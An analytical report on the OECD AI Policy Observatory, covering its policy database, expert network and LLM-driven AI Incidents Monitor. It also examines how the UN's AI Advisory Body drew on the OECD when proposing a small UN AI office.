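# The OECD AI Policy Observatory as a Model for a Small UN AI Office

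## What is the OECD AI Policy Observatory, and how does it gather its information?

The OECD AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) is an online platform where the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes data and analysis about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Its main resources are a database of what governments are doing about AI and a running record of harms and near-harms that news reports connect with AI systems. An informal network of experts advises on the work. The platform opened in February 2020. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) later used it as a reference point, and in September 2024 proposed a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

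The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. It does not make loans or regulate companies. Its staff, the Secretariat, gather comparable statistics and write analysis. Committees of government delegates agree on shared standards, and governments then compare themselves with their peers. The PISA tests, for example, compare the school performance of 15-year-olds across countries, and a poor result may embarrass a minister but carries no penalty.

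The shared standard for AI is a non-binding Recommendation that member countries adopted in May 2019, usually known as the OECD AI Principles. Five of its ten principles concern the values that AI systems should respect, such as fairness, transparency and safety. The other five recommend that governments invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, provide an enabling policy environment, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. The OECD describes the document as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders endorsed principles based on it in June 2019.

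A standard of that kind has little effect unless governments act on it. Audrey Plonk, then the OECD's new head of digital economy policy, told VentureBeat at the time of the launch that the organisation built the Observatory to get policymakers talking about how to carry out the principles, rather than leave them unused. She gave the example of a small country drafting a national AI strategy, which could use the site to look up what similar countries had done. The site opened on 27 February 2020 with four parts: the principles, OECD work on policy areas such as jobs and health, trends and data, and a country-by-country record of policies.

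### Three kinds of monitoring

People use the word "monitoring" for three different activities in this field. Policy monitoring means recording what governments decide and do about AI. Incident monitoring means recording harms and near-harms in which AI systems play a part. Compliance monitoring means checking whether states or companies meet their obligations, which requires some right to information or inspection.

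The Observatory monitors AI policies and incidents but not compliance, though two newer parts of the platform come close. The OECD.AI Index assesses how far countries have implemented the 2019 Recommendation, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*. Companies that develop advanced AI can also report on how they manage risk, under a framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process and opened in February 2025. Neither part checks compliance with an obligation, because the Recommendation is not binding and, as the OECD notes, the company reports are voluntary.

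### The policy database

The OECD started collecting national AI policies in a database in 2019, shortly before the website that houses it launched. The OECD and the European Commission developed the database jointly, according to the OECD's launch brochure, *A platform to share and shape AI policies*.

Most of the information comes from governments. Each country can appoint one or more national contact points, who ask the OECD for a link to an online survey. The OECD's guidance to them, last updated in February 2023, sets out three questions: which bodies coordinate AI policy across government, which initiatives carry out the five recommendations to governments, and which initiatives deal with ethical problems such as unfairness or lack of safety.

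For each initiative, the contact point chooses at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as "national strategies, agendas and plans". An initiative without one is less likely to appear in searches. The contact point also answers questions about the budget, any private funding, the principles that the initiative addresses and whether anyone has evaluated it. Initiatives must concern AI directly, so a data protection law qualifies only if it mentions AI or a related field such as automated decision-making.

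The database is updated continuously. Contact points can add a policy when it appears, and the OECD encourages them to correct old entries from their own country. OECD analysts also write and revise entries. For example, the database has an entry for itself, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), which a national contact point added on 9 July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated on 25 December. After that update, the overview field still read "To be determined".

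In February 2023 the database held over 800 initiatives from 69 countries (the OECD counts the European Union as one of them). The OECD has since replaced it with a redesigned version, the Policy Navigator. It says the new version covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, so this count is not exactly comparable with the earlier count of countries. The OECD still gives the figure "almost 70 countries" in a history of its AI work that runs to February 2026, but that figure probably comes from the old database.

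The obvious weakness is that governments report on themselves. A ministry has more reason to list a new strategy than to record that its funding ran out. The survey asks about budgets and evaluations, but the OECD's guidance allows a contact point who cannot answer a mandatory question to leave it blank and write to the Secretariat. The number of entries per country probably also depends on how diligent the contact point is.

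The OECD's analysts partly remedy this, as does the date of last update now shown on each Policy Navigator entry, but neither amounts to an inspection. The database is good evidence that a policy exists and of what its government says it is for, but readers need other sources to judge whether the policy works.

### The network of experts

The OECD's committee on digital economy policy decided in July 2019 to create the network, which the OECD calls ONE AI. The network first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020, at the same event where the OECD launched the Observatory. The OECD's (2020) account of that meeting lists representatives of 30 countries, the European Commission, and four recognised groups that speak for business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank also had seats.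 The Secretariat then invited more experts to fill gaps in the range of disciplines and interests.

The detailed work happens in smaller groups. In 2020 there were three, covering the classification of AI systems, guidance on the value-based principles, and guidance on the recommendations to governments. They were to send reports to the committee by the end of that year. A group on AI incidents followed in January 2023.

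The network, which the OECD calls an "informal advisory group", has influence but no formal authority. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) shows how its advice becomes an OECD position. The paper, written by three Secretariat staff members, sets out a standard form for describing what went wrong. The expert group on incidents discussed drafts at four meetings during 2024, and the OECD's working party of government delegates on AI took it up in June. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that had by then joined forces with the OECD, discussed it in November and approved it on 13 December. Experts shaped the text at every stage, but governments decided whether to publish it, and it came out in March 2025.

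The experts are not independent of governments and industry either. The group's four co-chairs came from the European Commission, two US government bodies and a Slovenian research institute, and the contributors included staff of IBM and Microsoft as well as officials from a dozen countries. The OECD regards this mix as a strength because it brings the people who would have to apply a standard together with those who draft it. The mix also makes the network unlikely to produce judgements that its members' employers would dislike.

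### The AI Incidents Monitor

The Monitor began in 2023 as the practical side of the expert group's work on incidents. In May 2024 the OECD published the definitions on which it now rests. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
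- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event in which one of these harms could plausibly follow but has not.

The raw material is news. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups reports of the same happening into "events". Since November 2024 AI models have done nearly everything else, in a sequence that the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes:

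1. The Monitor retrieves events that carry an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the majority decides. If an event starts out as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies, the event drops out.
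4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds tags for the type of harm, the people affected, the country and so on. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the system picks according to each outlet's rank in its own country.
5. The system compares the new summary with existing entries and finds the ten closest in meaning. The o3-mini model then judges whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the Monitor creates a new entry.

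Each day, the process takes in about 1,000 events that are one to four days old. The OECD gives two figures in the same document for how many incidents and hazards the process identifies, around 10 a day and around 30 a day. The live list in the OECD's *AIM* supports the higher figure. It held about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entries dated from 10 November 2026, and about 19,660 when they dated from 5 December, an increase of 29 a day.

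The Monitor's sequence includes no human reviewer, whereas people review each case before it enters the AI Incident Database, an older project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The published description of the Monitor may be out of date. It lists three categories for events, but the explanations attached to recent entries refer to two more, "complementary information" and "beneficial use".

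### From a fraud case to a database entry

In an entry dated 10 November 2026, for example, the Monitor summarised news reports of Christopher Woolcott's suspended sentence. Woolcott, a shareholder in Touchstone Exploration, had invented a £154 million takeover bid for the company. According to the three-line summary, he had used ChatGPT to generate forged documents and fake identities, in the hope of moving the share price.

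The tags place the case in financial services, with business as the affected party and "economic/property" as the type of harm. The system's task was "content generation", and its autonomy was at the lowest level, meaning it only supported a human. A short explanation, also written by a model, justifies the label "incident" on the ground that the misuse of ChatGPT "directly led to financial harm".

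That last step is doubtful. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, stated in *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences* that Woolcott stood to gain from any rise in the share price "had the fake takeover bid been announced to the market", which implies that the bid was never announced. If so, the fraud probably didn't move the share price or cost investors any money, and the case looks closer to the OECD's definition of a hazard. The model's explanation is inconsistent on this point, since it later mentions only "potential" economic damage.

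The Monitor does not always give similar cases the same label. In early December, bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a fraudster who had used AI-generated photographs. He lost nothing, and the Monitor labelled this an incident. In the same week, Greek cybersecurity teams repelled AI-driven attacks on two ministries without damage, and the Monitor labelled this a hazard.

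Other entries are events only in a loose sense. When Elon Musk warned in interviews that AI might lead to human extinction, the OECD's *AIM* listed the warning as a hazard. It also listed a lawsuit by the Dutch data company Icecat against OpenAI as an incident, although no court had yet ruled on the claim. A single fall in the price of Bitcoin on 4 December, which followed fears that AI could break its encryption, appears twice under different titles, although step 5 is meant to prevent such duplicates.

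### What a record based on news can show

These are single entries out of nearly 20,000, so they do not give an error rate. But they do mean that the total should be treated as a rough measure of how often the press reports that AI has done or might do damage, not as a count of harms.

The OECD is fairly open about the tool's limits. It calls the tool an "automated media discourse monitor", marks it as a beta version and warns that it does not independently verify the information. The OECD's *AI Incidents* also accepts that cases in the media are likely to be only a small subset of all incidents. The OECD argues that news is a practical place to start because many incidents never become public, and that real cases test whether the definitions work.

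Trends are harder to interpret. On that same page the OECD writes of an "exponential increase" in AI incidents, but according to a note on the live list, incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both statements can be true if coverage of AI has grown even faster, in which case the rise in entries is weak evidence about whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) takes a more careful approach, sorting the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracking which are gaining or losing coverage relative to the others.

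A better record would need reports from people who know about a failure before journalists do, and the 2025 reporting framework is meant to collect them. Perset and colleagues started with 88 criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 to cover gaps. Of these 29 criteria, a person filing a report must complete seven: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

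The names of the AI system and the company that built or deployed it are optional. That makes the form easier to complete for someone with partial knowledge, such as a patient or a job applicant, but a regulator could not rely on the answers to find every incident involving one product. The framework does not require anyone to report anything, though national authorities may make more of the fields mandatory in their own schemes.

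The OECD planned to test the form by letting anyone submit incidents to the Monitor. In early December 2026, 21 months after publication, it still said the submission process was under development. It also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which would help with cases like Icecat's.

### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI, and the platform in 2026

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in June 2020 as a separate coalition of governments, with its secretariat at the OECD. GPAI and the OECD ran parallel AI programmes for four years, then combined them in July 2024 at a summit in New Delhi. The integrated partnership included all OECD members and the European Union, plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the number of member countries to 46.

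The merger brought governments outside the OECD into the body that approved the incident reporting framework, and the OECD presents the Observatory as a source of evidence for both organisations. The OECD still runs the Observatory with its own staff and definitions.

The platform has grown well beyond its original four parts. Besides the Policy Navigator and the Monitor, the OECD offers country dashboards, live data on AI investment and research, and a catalogue of tools for making AI systems trustworthy. It has also published trial indicators that compare AI capabilities with human abilities. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes a newer experiment for governments with less experience of AI policy, in which officials fill in a questionnaire about what their country already has and an AI tool suggests relevant examples from elsewhere.

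Outside partners provide some of the Observatory's funding, data and labour. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, supports the Monitor, and Germany has supported the OECD's programme on AI and work, which contributed to the Observatory's early efforts to measure AI. Microsoft and LinkedIn supplied data at the launch. National governments provide the contact points who fill in the policy survey, so ministry staff, rather than OECD staff in Paris, do much of the work behind the database.

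## What did the UN's advisers say about the OECD when they designed an AI office?

The UN's advisers proposed working with the OECD but did not propose copying its Observatory. In September 2024 they recommended that the new UN bodies build on OECD research, and suggested that a small AI office collect examples of AI laws and policies with the OECD's help. The OECD had offered more help than this six months earlier, including a policy database that might carry the UN's name.

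Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members came from government, business, academia and civil society and served in a personal capacity. Under their terms of reference, they had a year to produce two reports. The first was to analyse the options for governing AI internationally, and the second could include detailed recommendations on a new international agency.

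Under the same terms, the members had to use existing platforms and partners and avoid duplicating existing forums. This probably explains much of how they dealt with the OECD.

### The interim report's list of tasks

The first report, the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), came out on 21 December, eight weeks after the members were appointed. They used the OECD's definition of AI and named the OECD, the EU, the G7, the G20 and UNESCO among the "complementary governance initiatives". They added that many communities, particularly in the Global South, had been largely missing from these discussions.

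The UN's advisers also found that no authoritative institution existed to assess AI independently and inclusively. They suggested a "global analytical observatory function" and an expert body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

The observatory that the members had in mind differed from the OECD's platform. It would coordinate research on AI's social impact in fields such as labour, education and public health, according to *United Nations Publishes Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, a summary by the consultancy Access Partnership. The OECD also does research of that kind, but it is not the core of the Observatory's work.

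The UN AI Advisory Body (2023) called its list of seven governance functions the central piece of its report. The functions ranged from scanning for future risks, which needs little institutional power, to enforcing binding norms, which needs a great deal. In an accompanying table, the Advisory Body listed 15 narrower tasks and estimated how long each would take to establish. It expected most of the research and convening tasks to take six to twelve months, and enforcement, emergency response and verification to take more than three years.

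The first of the 15 was called "scientific assessment" but described policy monitoring, with a public review of international, regional and national AI policies at least every six months. The OECD was already doing something very similar.

### The OECD's reply

The Advisory Body invited comments until 31 March 2024, and its secretariat asked the OECD, among others, to contribute. The OECD's working party on AI considered a draft at two meetings. The OECD (2024) then returned the UN's table with an extra column listing the OECD's existing work on each of the 15 tasks. In nine rows it also proposed a "possible action" with the UN. The rows below are the most relevant to the Observatory.

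| Task in the UN table | Time to set up | OECD work cited | Joint action offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review AI policies every six months | 6–12 months | Policy database | Add missing UN members, possibly under joint branding |
| Scan for risks that cross borders | 6–12 months | Expert group on AI futures | A place for a UN Secretariat representative |
| Rate AI models by risk | 6–12 months | Framework for classifying AI systems | Workshops |
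| Convene stakeholders to compare policies | 6–12 months | Network of experts | No specific action, but UN help in widening participation |
| Align norms and share good practice | 12–24 months | AI Principles, policy database, catalogue of tools | Expand the catalogue |
| Enforcement, including information sharing and dispute resolution | Over 36 months | AI Incidents Monitor, complaints procedure for multinationals | A possible version 2.0 of the Monitor |
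| Verify compliance with international law | Over 36 months | Method for assessing certification schemes | None |

The policy review was the closest match. The OECD surveyed its national contact points every six months, the same interval as in the UN table, but published the resulting review only once a year. The database then covered 70 jurisdictions, so it lacked more than 120 of the UN's 193 members. The OECD proposed adding them and suggested that the database's branding could reflect a "tripartite co-operation", since the European Commission was already a partner.

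The OECD argued that sharing the database would reduce the extra work for governments, because many of them already reported to it. This is a real advantage, but a smaller one for governments that had never taken part, since they would have to start reporting in any case.

The OECD's work matched other tasks less closely. One task in the UN table was to place existing and upcoming AI models on a four-step scale, from "untenable" to low or no risk. The OECD's classification framework helps officials think about a system's risks by describing its context, data, model and output. It does not score models, and the OECD said only that the framework "could be helpful" in defining thresholds. Another task was joint research and development for people without access to AI tools. For this, the OECD listed six of its reports and offered policy advice.

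The table had no separate row for incidents. The OECD placed its AI Incidents Monitor under "enforcement", a task that covered mutual reassurance between countries, the sharing of sensitive information, dispute resolution and liability. The connection is weak, because a record built from news reports cannot settle a dispute or reveal what a company has kept confidential. The common reporting framework, which the OECD was then still drafting, fits the task better. The OECD did not explain what a version 2.0 of the Monitor would contain or who would run it.

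The OECD had little to offer for the hardest items on the list. For verifying compliance with international law, it pointed to a process for checking whether certification schemes agree with its guidance on responsible business. That process does not inspect AI systems.

The OECD also commented on the division of work, crediting the UN with "undisputed expertise" in capacity building, AI for social benefit and human rights law, and describing its own main role as a forum for expert analysis and the exchange of good practice. It noted that eight international organisations, including the UN, already coordinated their AI work through the GlobalPolicy.ai platform. It warned that the UN's horizon scanning should complement the international AI safety report and summits that governments had started.

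The OECD had an interest in the outcome, and its 15 answers showed that work was already under way in the area a new UN body would enter. Its most concrete offers would also have kept the work inside OECD structures, with the UN joining an OECD expert group and adding its name to an OECD database.

### A small office to connect the other bodies

The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out in September 2024. By then the members had received more than 250 written submissions, so the OECD's was one voice among many. They made seven recommendations. Six were for new arrangements:

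- an international scientific panel on AI;
- a policy dialogue between governments and other stakeholders, twice a year;
- an exchange where standards bodies could compare their work;
- a network of centres that would train people and share computing power;
- a global fund for countries that lack such resources;
- a framework for governing the data used to train AI.

The seventh was an AI office inside the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. The members described it as the "glue" between the other six. It would support them, talk to companies, academics and civil society, advise the Secretary-General, and coordinate the UN's agencies.

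The members gave several reasons for keeping the office small. Governments had shown little support for an expensive new organisation, and the members wanted something the UN could realistically achieve within a year. One office serving several bodies would cost less than separate secretariats. It could borrow staff from agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and use the UN's existing funding and administrative procedures. Placing it under the Secretary-General would give it links across the UN without tying it to one agency's mandate.

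The advisers suggested a lot of work for the office's first year. It would help recruit the scientific panel, run the policy dialogues and work out how the fund should operate, aiming to pay for the first projects within six months of the fund's creation. It would also classify governance risks, review AI policy worldwide and map the organisations involved. Member states would receive a progress report every quarter.

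That is a long list for a "light" office, and the members did not say how many people it would need or what it would cost, though they estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year. Borrowed staff would help, but the agencies that would lend them have their own AI programmes to run.

### Why the office would not check compliance

These duties did not include monitoring compliance. The members concluded that the case for an agency with "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had not been made. Respondents to the interim report had pointed to a more basic obstacle, because states would have to accept treaty obligations before an agency could verify compliance with them.

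Not everyone agreed. Some of those consulted asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth", beyond mere coordination. The members left the option open in case the risks became more serious. They suggested three developments that might justify a stronger institution:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- the use of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state;
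- signs of "superintelligence", which they said was absent from the systems of 2024.

An agency created in those circumstances could verify compliance and investigate reports of incidents. The members looked for lessons in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, but they doubted that its approach would transfer easily. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material involved. The most powerful AI, by contrast, is spread across companies and countries.

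They also admitted that waiting for a threat to appear might mean responding too late. They proposed using the scientific panel and the policy dialogue to watch for threats. This would only partly solve the problem, because the panel would mostly summarise other people's research and governments would share incidents only if they chose to. A developer could still hide a dangerous system from the panel and the dialogue.

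### What the final report asks of the OECD

The final report mentions the OECD in several places, usually in a list of organisations. Three passages are most relevant to whether the OECD could serve as a model.

The UN AI Advisory Body said the scientific panel should "partner with and build on" research by other international institutions, such as the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. It also said the AI office should develop partnerships with leading organisations outside the UN, and named only the OECD as an example. The office could also keep a repository of laws, policies and institutions from around the world for use in the policy dialogue, "working with existing efforts, such as OECD".

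The repository is the part of the UN design that most resembles the Observatory, but it is less ambitious than the OECD's policy database. The members described it as a collection of examples for delegates to consider. They included it in a list of operational suggestions, as something the office "could" do, and left it out of the office's formal mandate.

This part of the plan had shrunk since the interim report, which proposed a public review of the world's AI policies at least every six months. In its place were the optional repository and the first-year policy review, whose stated purpose was to guide the office's own work. The members gave no reason for the change, though people they consulted had asked for a more detailed analysis of existing efforts. The OECD's offer may have persuaded them that someone else was already collecting the information. A regular global review would also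 have been a heavy task for a small office.

The members dealt with incidents separately, in the policy dialogue, where governments would voluntarily share significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of state agencies to respond. They compared this with how countries exchange information on nuclear safety through the IAEA and on disease outbreaks through the World Health Organization. They also suggested workshops on the threshold at which an incident should be tracked and reported.

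Such a system would capture far fewer cases than the OECD's Monitor, but it could produce better information about each one, since the account would come from the authorities that dealt with it. Governments have reasons not to report their own failures, though, and a record based on news does not depend on their cooperation, so the two approaches could complement each other. The final report does not mention the Monitor or take up the OECD's suggestion of a joint version.

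### Was the Observatory a model?

The text of the final report never names the OECD's Observatory. A footnote links to the Observatory's website, but only for the definition of an AI system. The only observatory the members name is the African Observatory on Responsible AI, in an annex that lists their consultations.

The advisers cited bodies other than the OECD as precedents. For the scientific panel, they cited the IPCC and three other scientific bodies, on atomic radiation, biodiversity and Antarctica, but warned against copying any of them directly because none was perfectly suited to AI. For the office, they pointed to the AI institutes and offices that Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU had set up.

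Even for peer review, a typical OECD method, the advisers used the Financial Action Task Force as their example. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering. Countries that ignore its recommendations risk their reputations, and the advisers thought this was a useful template for AI.

The members doubted, however, that letting countries outside the OECD adhere to its AI Principles would deliver "representation and legitimacy" quickly enough. They counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, one of which was the OECD Principles. Their diagram of the system accordingly labels the UN the "enabling connector" and shows the OECD as one of several organisations for it to connect.

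The case for calling the Observatory a model therefore rests on its resemblance to what the advisers proposed. The interim report's six-monthly policy review was so close to the OECD's existing work that the OECD could respond with a database it had already built, and the repository in the final report is a smaller version of the same idea. But many organisations keep lists of laws, and the advisers included the OECD as a partner for this work without recommending its methods or structure.

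It is more plausible that the OECD's work made a small office easier to propose, because the UN would not have to build a policy database from scratch. The members did not make that argument explicitly. They did write that the UN should "step aside" in some areas and work closely with existing efforts, but they did not say which areas.

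## Can a body built for OECD members be a model for the whole UN?

A UN office could copy most of the Observatory's methods but not the organisation behind them. Most UN members had no part in choosing what the Observatory records. The Observatory also does not test AI systems or assess the science, work that several commentators wanted the UN to help with in 2024.

The UN could copy the Observatory by running a separate survey with its own definitions and staff, or reuse it by drawing on the OECD's database, perhaps after adding the countries missing from it. Much depends on this choice, because arguments for one option often count against the other.

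### Why build a second one?

The simplest argument for reusing the Observatory is that it already exists. In April 2026 the OECD (2026) described it to the organisers of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met that July. The Observatory's policy database held over 2,200 initiatives from more than 88 jurisdictions and organisations in April, about twice as many initiatives as two years earlier.

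The Observatory's methods also need no treaty or inspectors. Governments mostly send in policies they have already announced, so they give up very little by taking part. Soon after the launch, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for global AI regulation, called the Observatory an "intergovernmental, yet informal forum" with the flexibility that the initial stages of global coordination require.

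A second survey would also burden officials, because it would often go to the people who already answer the OECD's. The OECD made this argument in 2024, when it offered to share its database, and in its 2026 submission it urged the Global Dialogue three times to avoid duplication. The OECD stands to gain if the UN agrees. But Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, also warned that duplication can be counterproductive, even though it was arguing for a new UN body.

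At least 100 UN members are still missing from the database, however, and they have no existing survey to duplicate.

The UN's Scientific Panel, a group of 40 experts, already uses some of the OECD's work. According to the OECD (2026), the panel's July 2026 preliminary report cites the Observatory and the AI Incidents Monitor, among other resources.

### The 118 countries outside

To measure gaps in representation, the UN AI Advisory Body checked in 2024 which of the 193 UN member states had taken part in each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. These were the OECD AI Principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), one initiative each from the G7, the G20, and the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention.

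They found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them:

| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 193 | 118 | 61% |

The choice of initiatives affects the result. The seven countries that had joined all seven were the G7 members, and only they could have done so, because one of the documents was a G7 statement. The advisers also left out agreements made inside the UN system, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like* (2026), a comparison of international AI documents, describes that recommendation as the only one that all recognised countries adopted by consensus. So the 118 countries share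 some commitments on AI, but they lack a place in the smaller groups where much of the early work happened.

The advisers accepted that small groups make sense while governments are still experimenting. They thought broad representation mattered more as the rules matured, both for fairness and because AI crosses borders.

The gap is wider for the OECD's own standard, the Recommendation on AI. All 38 OECD members and eight other countries have signed up to it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like*. That is 46 countries, about a quarter of the UN's membership. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) names five of the non-members that have signed up, only one of them African: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay.

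### Being in the database and deciding what it records

A country does not have to sign anything to appear in the Observatory's database. In 2024 the OECD said the database already covered partner countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia, and that it was adding policies from countries in an African Union working group on AI. The database also has an entry for the UN's Advisory Body.

But being in the database does not give a country or organisation a say in its design. The OECD built the survey around its own Recommendation, and its definition of an AI incident determines what the Monitor counts. Some governments outside the OECD have had a vote on incident reporting since GPAI partnered with the OECD in 2024, but most of the 118 have not.

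This could change what the database is useful for. The UN's advisers listed subjects that mattered to some regions but were rarely on the major initiatives' agendas. These subjects included access to computing power, control over training data, help building AI skills, and the use of AI in armed conflict. A government whose main problem is affording computing power would learn little from a list of other countries' strategies. It would want to know who offers access and on what terms.

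David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, raised a related doubt in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), although he did not mention the OECD or its Observatory. He noted that the advisers had identified the concentration of power in a few companies and states as a central problem, and asked why their remedy was "interoperability", meaning rules that fit together across borders. Predictable rules help multinational companies, but a country might have good reasons to regulate differently.

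His question applies to the Observatory too, because the OECD promotes its common definitions largely as a way to make national rules compatible. A shared database does not force countries to adopt the same rules, and could even help them find alternatives. But a survey organised around OECD recommendations makes it easier to see whether a country follows them than whether it has a better approach.

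Kaye also wanted civil society groups and technical experts to have seats in any new forum and the right to chair parts of it. He criticised the interim report for never mentioning the UN's human rights office, which the final report did mention. He had also suggested using competition law against concentrated power, but the advisers left that to national and regional authorities.

### Is openness enough?

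The OECD answers the charge of exclusiveness by saying that non-members can take part. They can adhere to the AI Principles, and GPAI has members on six continents. For its new policy toolkit, the OECD held workshops with countries in Africa, Asia, Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean. It also argues that inclusion achieves little unless countries have the knowledge and capacity to participate. This is a fair warning to the UN, because being one of its 193 members does little for a country whose ministry has no one to send to meetings.

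The UN's advisers doubted that such openness, whether at the OECD, in the G7's Hiroshima process or under the Council of Europe's convention, would bring legitimacy quickly enough. The pace of uptake since then supports their view. Only eight non-members have signed up in the seven years since 2019, and almost 150 countries are still outside.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, written after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They wrote that the OECD's limited membership and reputation as a "club of rich nations" had hampered earlier attempts to internationalise its work. China is an OECD "Key Partner", but they thought it unlikely that China could join such work as an equal.

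This objection is a stronger argument against reusing the Observatory than against copying it. A UN survey with questions chosen by all 193 members would answer the objection, but the UN would lose the savings that make reuse attractive.

The UN and the OECD could compromise on a joint database, with the UN helping to choose the survey questions. The OECD's 2024 offer mentioned shared branding but not a UN say over the survey. If the UN is worried about legitimacy, it should give more weight to helping choose the questions than to shared branding.

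### What would a UN office have to supply itself?

The Observatory looks lean partly because many of the people who contribute to it work elsewhere. In its 2024 reply to the UN, the OECD said the policy survey had help from three other parts of the organisation, which deal with development, public administration, and small firms and regions. A fourth part studies AI's effects on jobs and health. The catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI also had help from outside the OECD, from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission, Britain's AI Standards Hub and the non-profit Partnership on AI.

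Government delegates also provide unpaid help. In *Steering AI's Future*, a report on how governments can prepare for new technology, Perset, Aranda and Rispal credit input from delegates to three OECD groups: the working party on AI, another on biotechnology, nanotechnology and converging technologies, and the committee on science and technology policy. The OECD did not have to create the last two for AI.

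A UN office would first need a contact in each government. UN agencies have their own contacts, but the advisers noted that these are specialised. UNESCO deals with ministries of education, science and culture; the International Telecommunication Union with telecoms ministries; and the International Labour Organization with labour ministries. None of these contacts can easily answer for a whole government's AI policy, so the office would have to persuade up to 193 governments to name someone who could.

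It would also need analysts to check the answers and a committee where governments could settle definitions. The missing countries would probably be the most expensive to add. In its 2026 submission, the OECD says that many developing economies lack the data, skills, finance and policy tools to govern AI. A ministry in that position may need help writing a policy before it can report one.

The UN does, however, have existing work to build on. Its February 2024 survey of 57 UN entities, 44 of which replied, found 50 documents on AI governance. UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is for AI could supply some of the missing information. Staff borrowed from such agencies could also help, but the advisers found that the agencies' work had developed without an overall strategy, so someone would have to bring it together.

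A UN observatory is still possible, but it is hard to reconcile with a "light" office that already had a long list of other duties. Reusing the OECD's work would cost less, though a separate UN survey would better represent the UN's full membership.

### Could it replace scientific assessment or testing?

Even with a perfect version of the Observatory, the UN would know what governments had announced and what the press had reported, but not what the newest AI systems can do or whether their safeguards work.

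*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 article on the Observatory's own blog, says that incident trackers, including the OECD's, "undoubtedly just scratch the surface". Companies hold most of the data on AI's effects and publish very little of it. They also build most of the systems. In 2023, industry produced 51 notable AI models and universities produced 15.

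Apollo Research wanted the UN to help fill this gap. In March 2024 it proposed a "UN AI Observatory", which would have had little in common with the OECD's beyond the name. Its main subject would be evaluations, the systematic measurement of what an AI system can do, how likely it is to do it, and whether it behaves as people intended. Apollo proposed three roles:

- **Improving the science of testing.** The new body would hold a yearly research conference and help researchers find funding and computing power. Two problems it could work on are whether a test measures the intended property and whether the results are repeatable.
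- **Connecting national testers.** It would run a protected channel through which government AI safety institutes could share findings, including with countries that have no institute.
- **Tracking incidents.** Companies and national databases would report harms and near-misses to it, and it would stand in for countries without a database. It might also pay rewards for reports and offer whistleblowers a secure channel.

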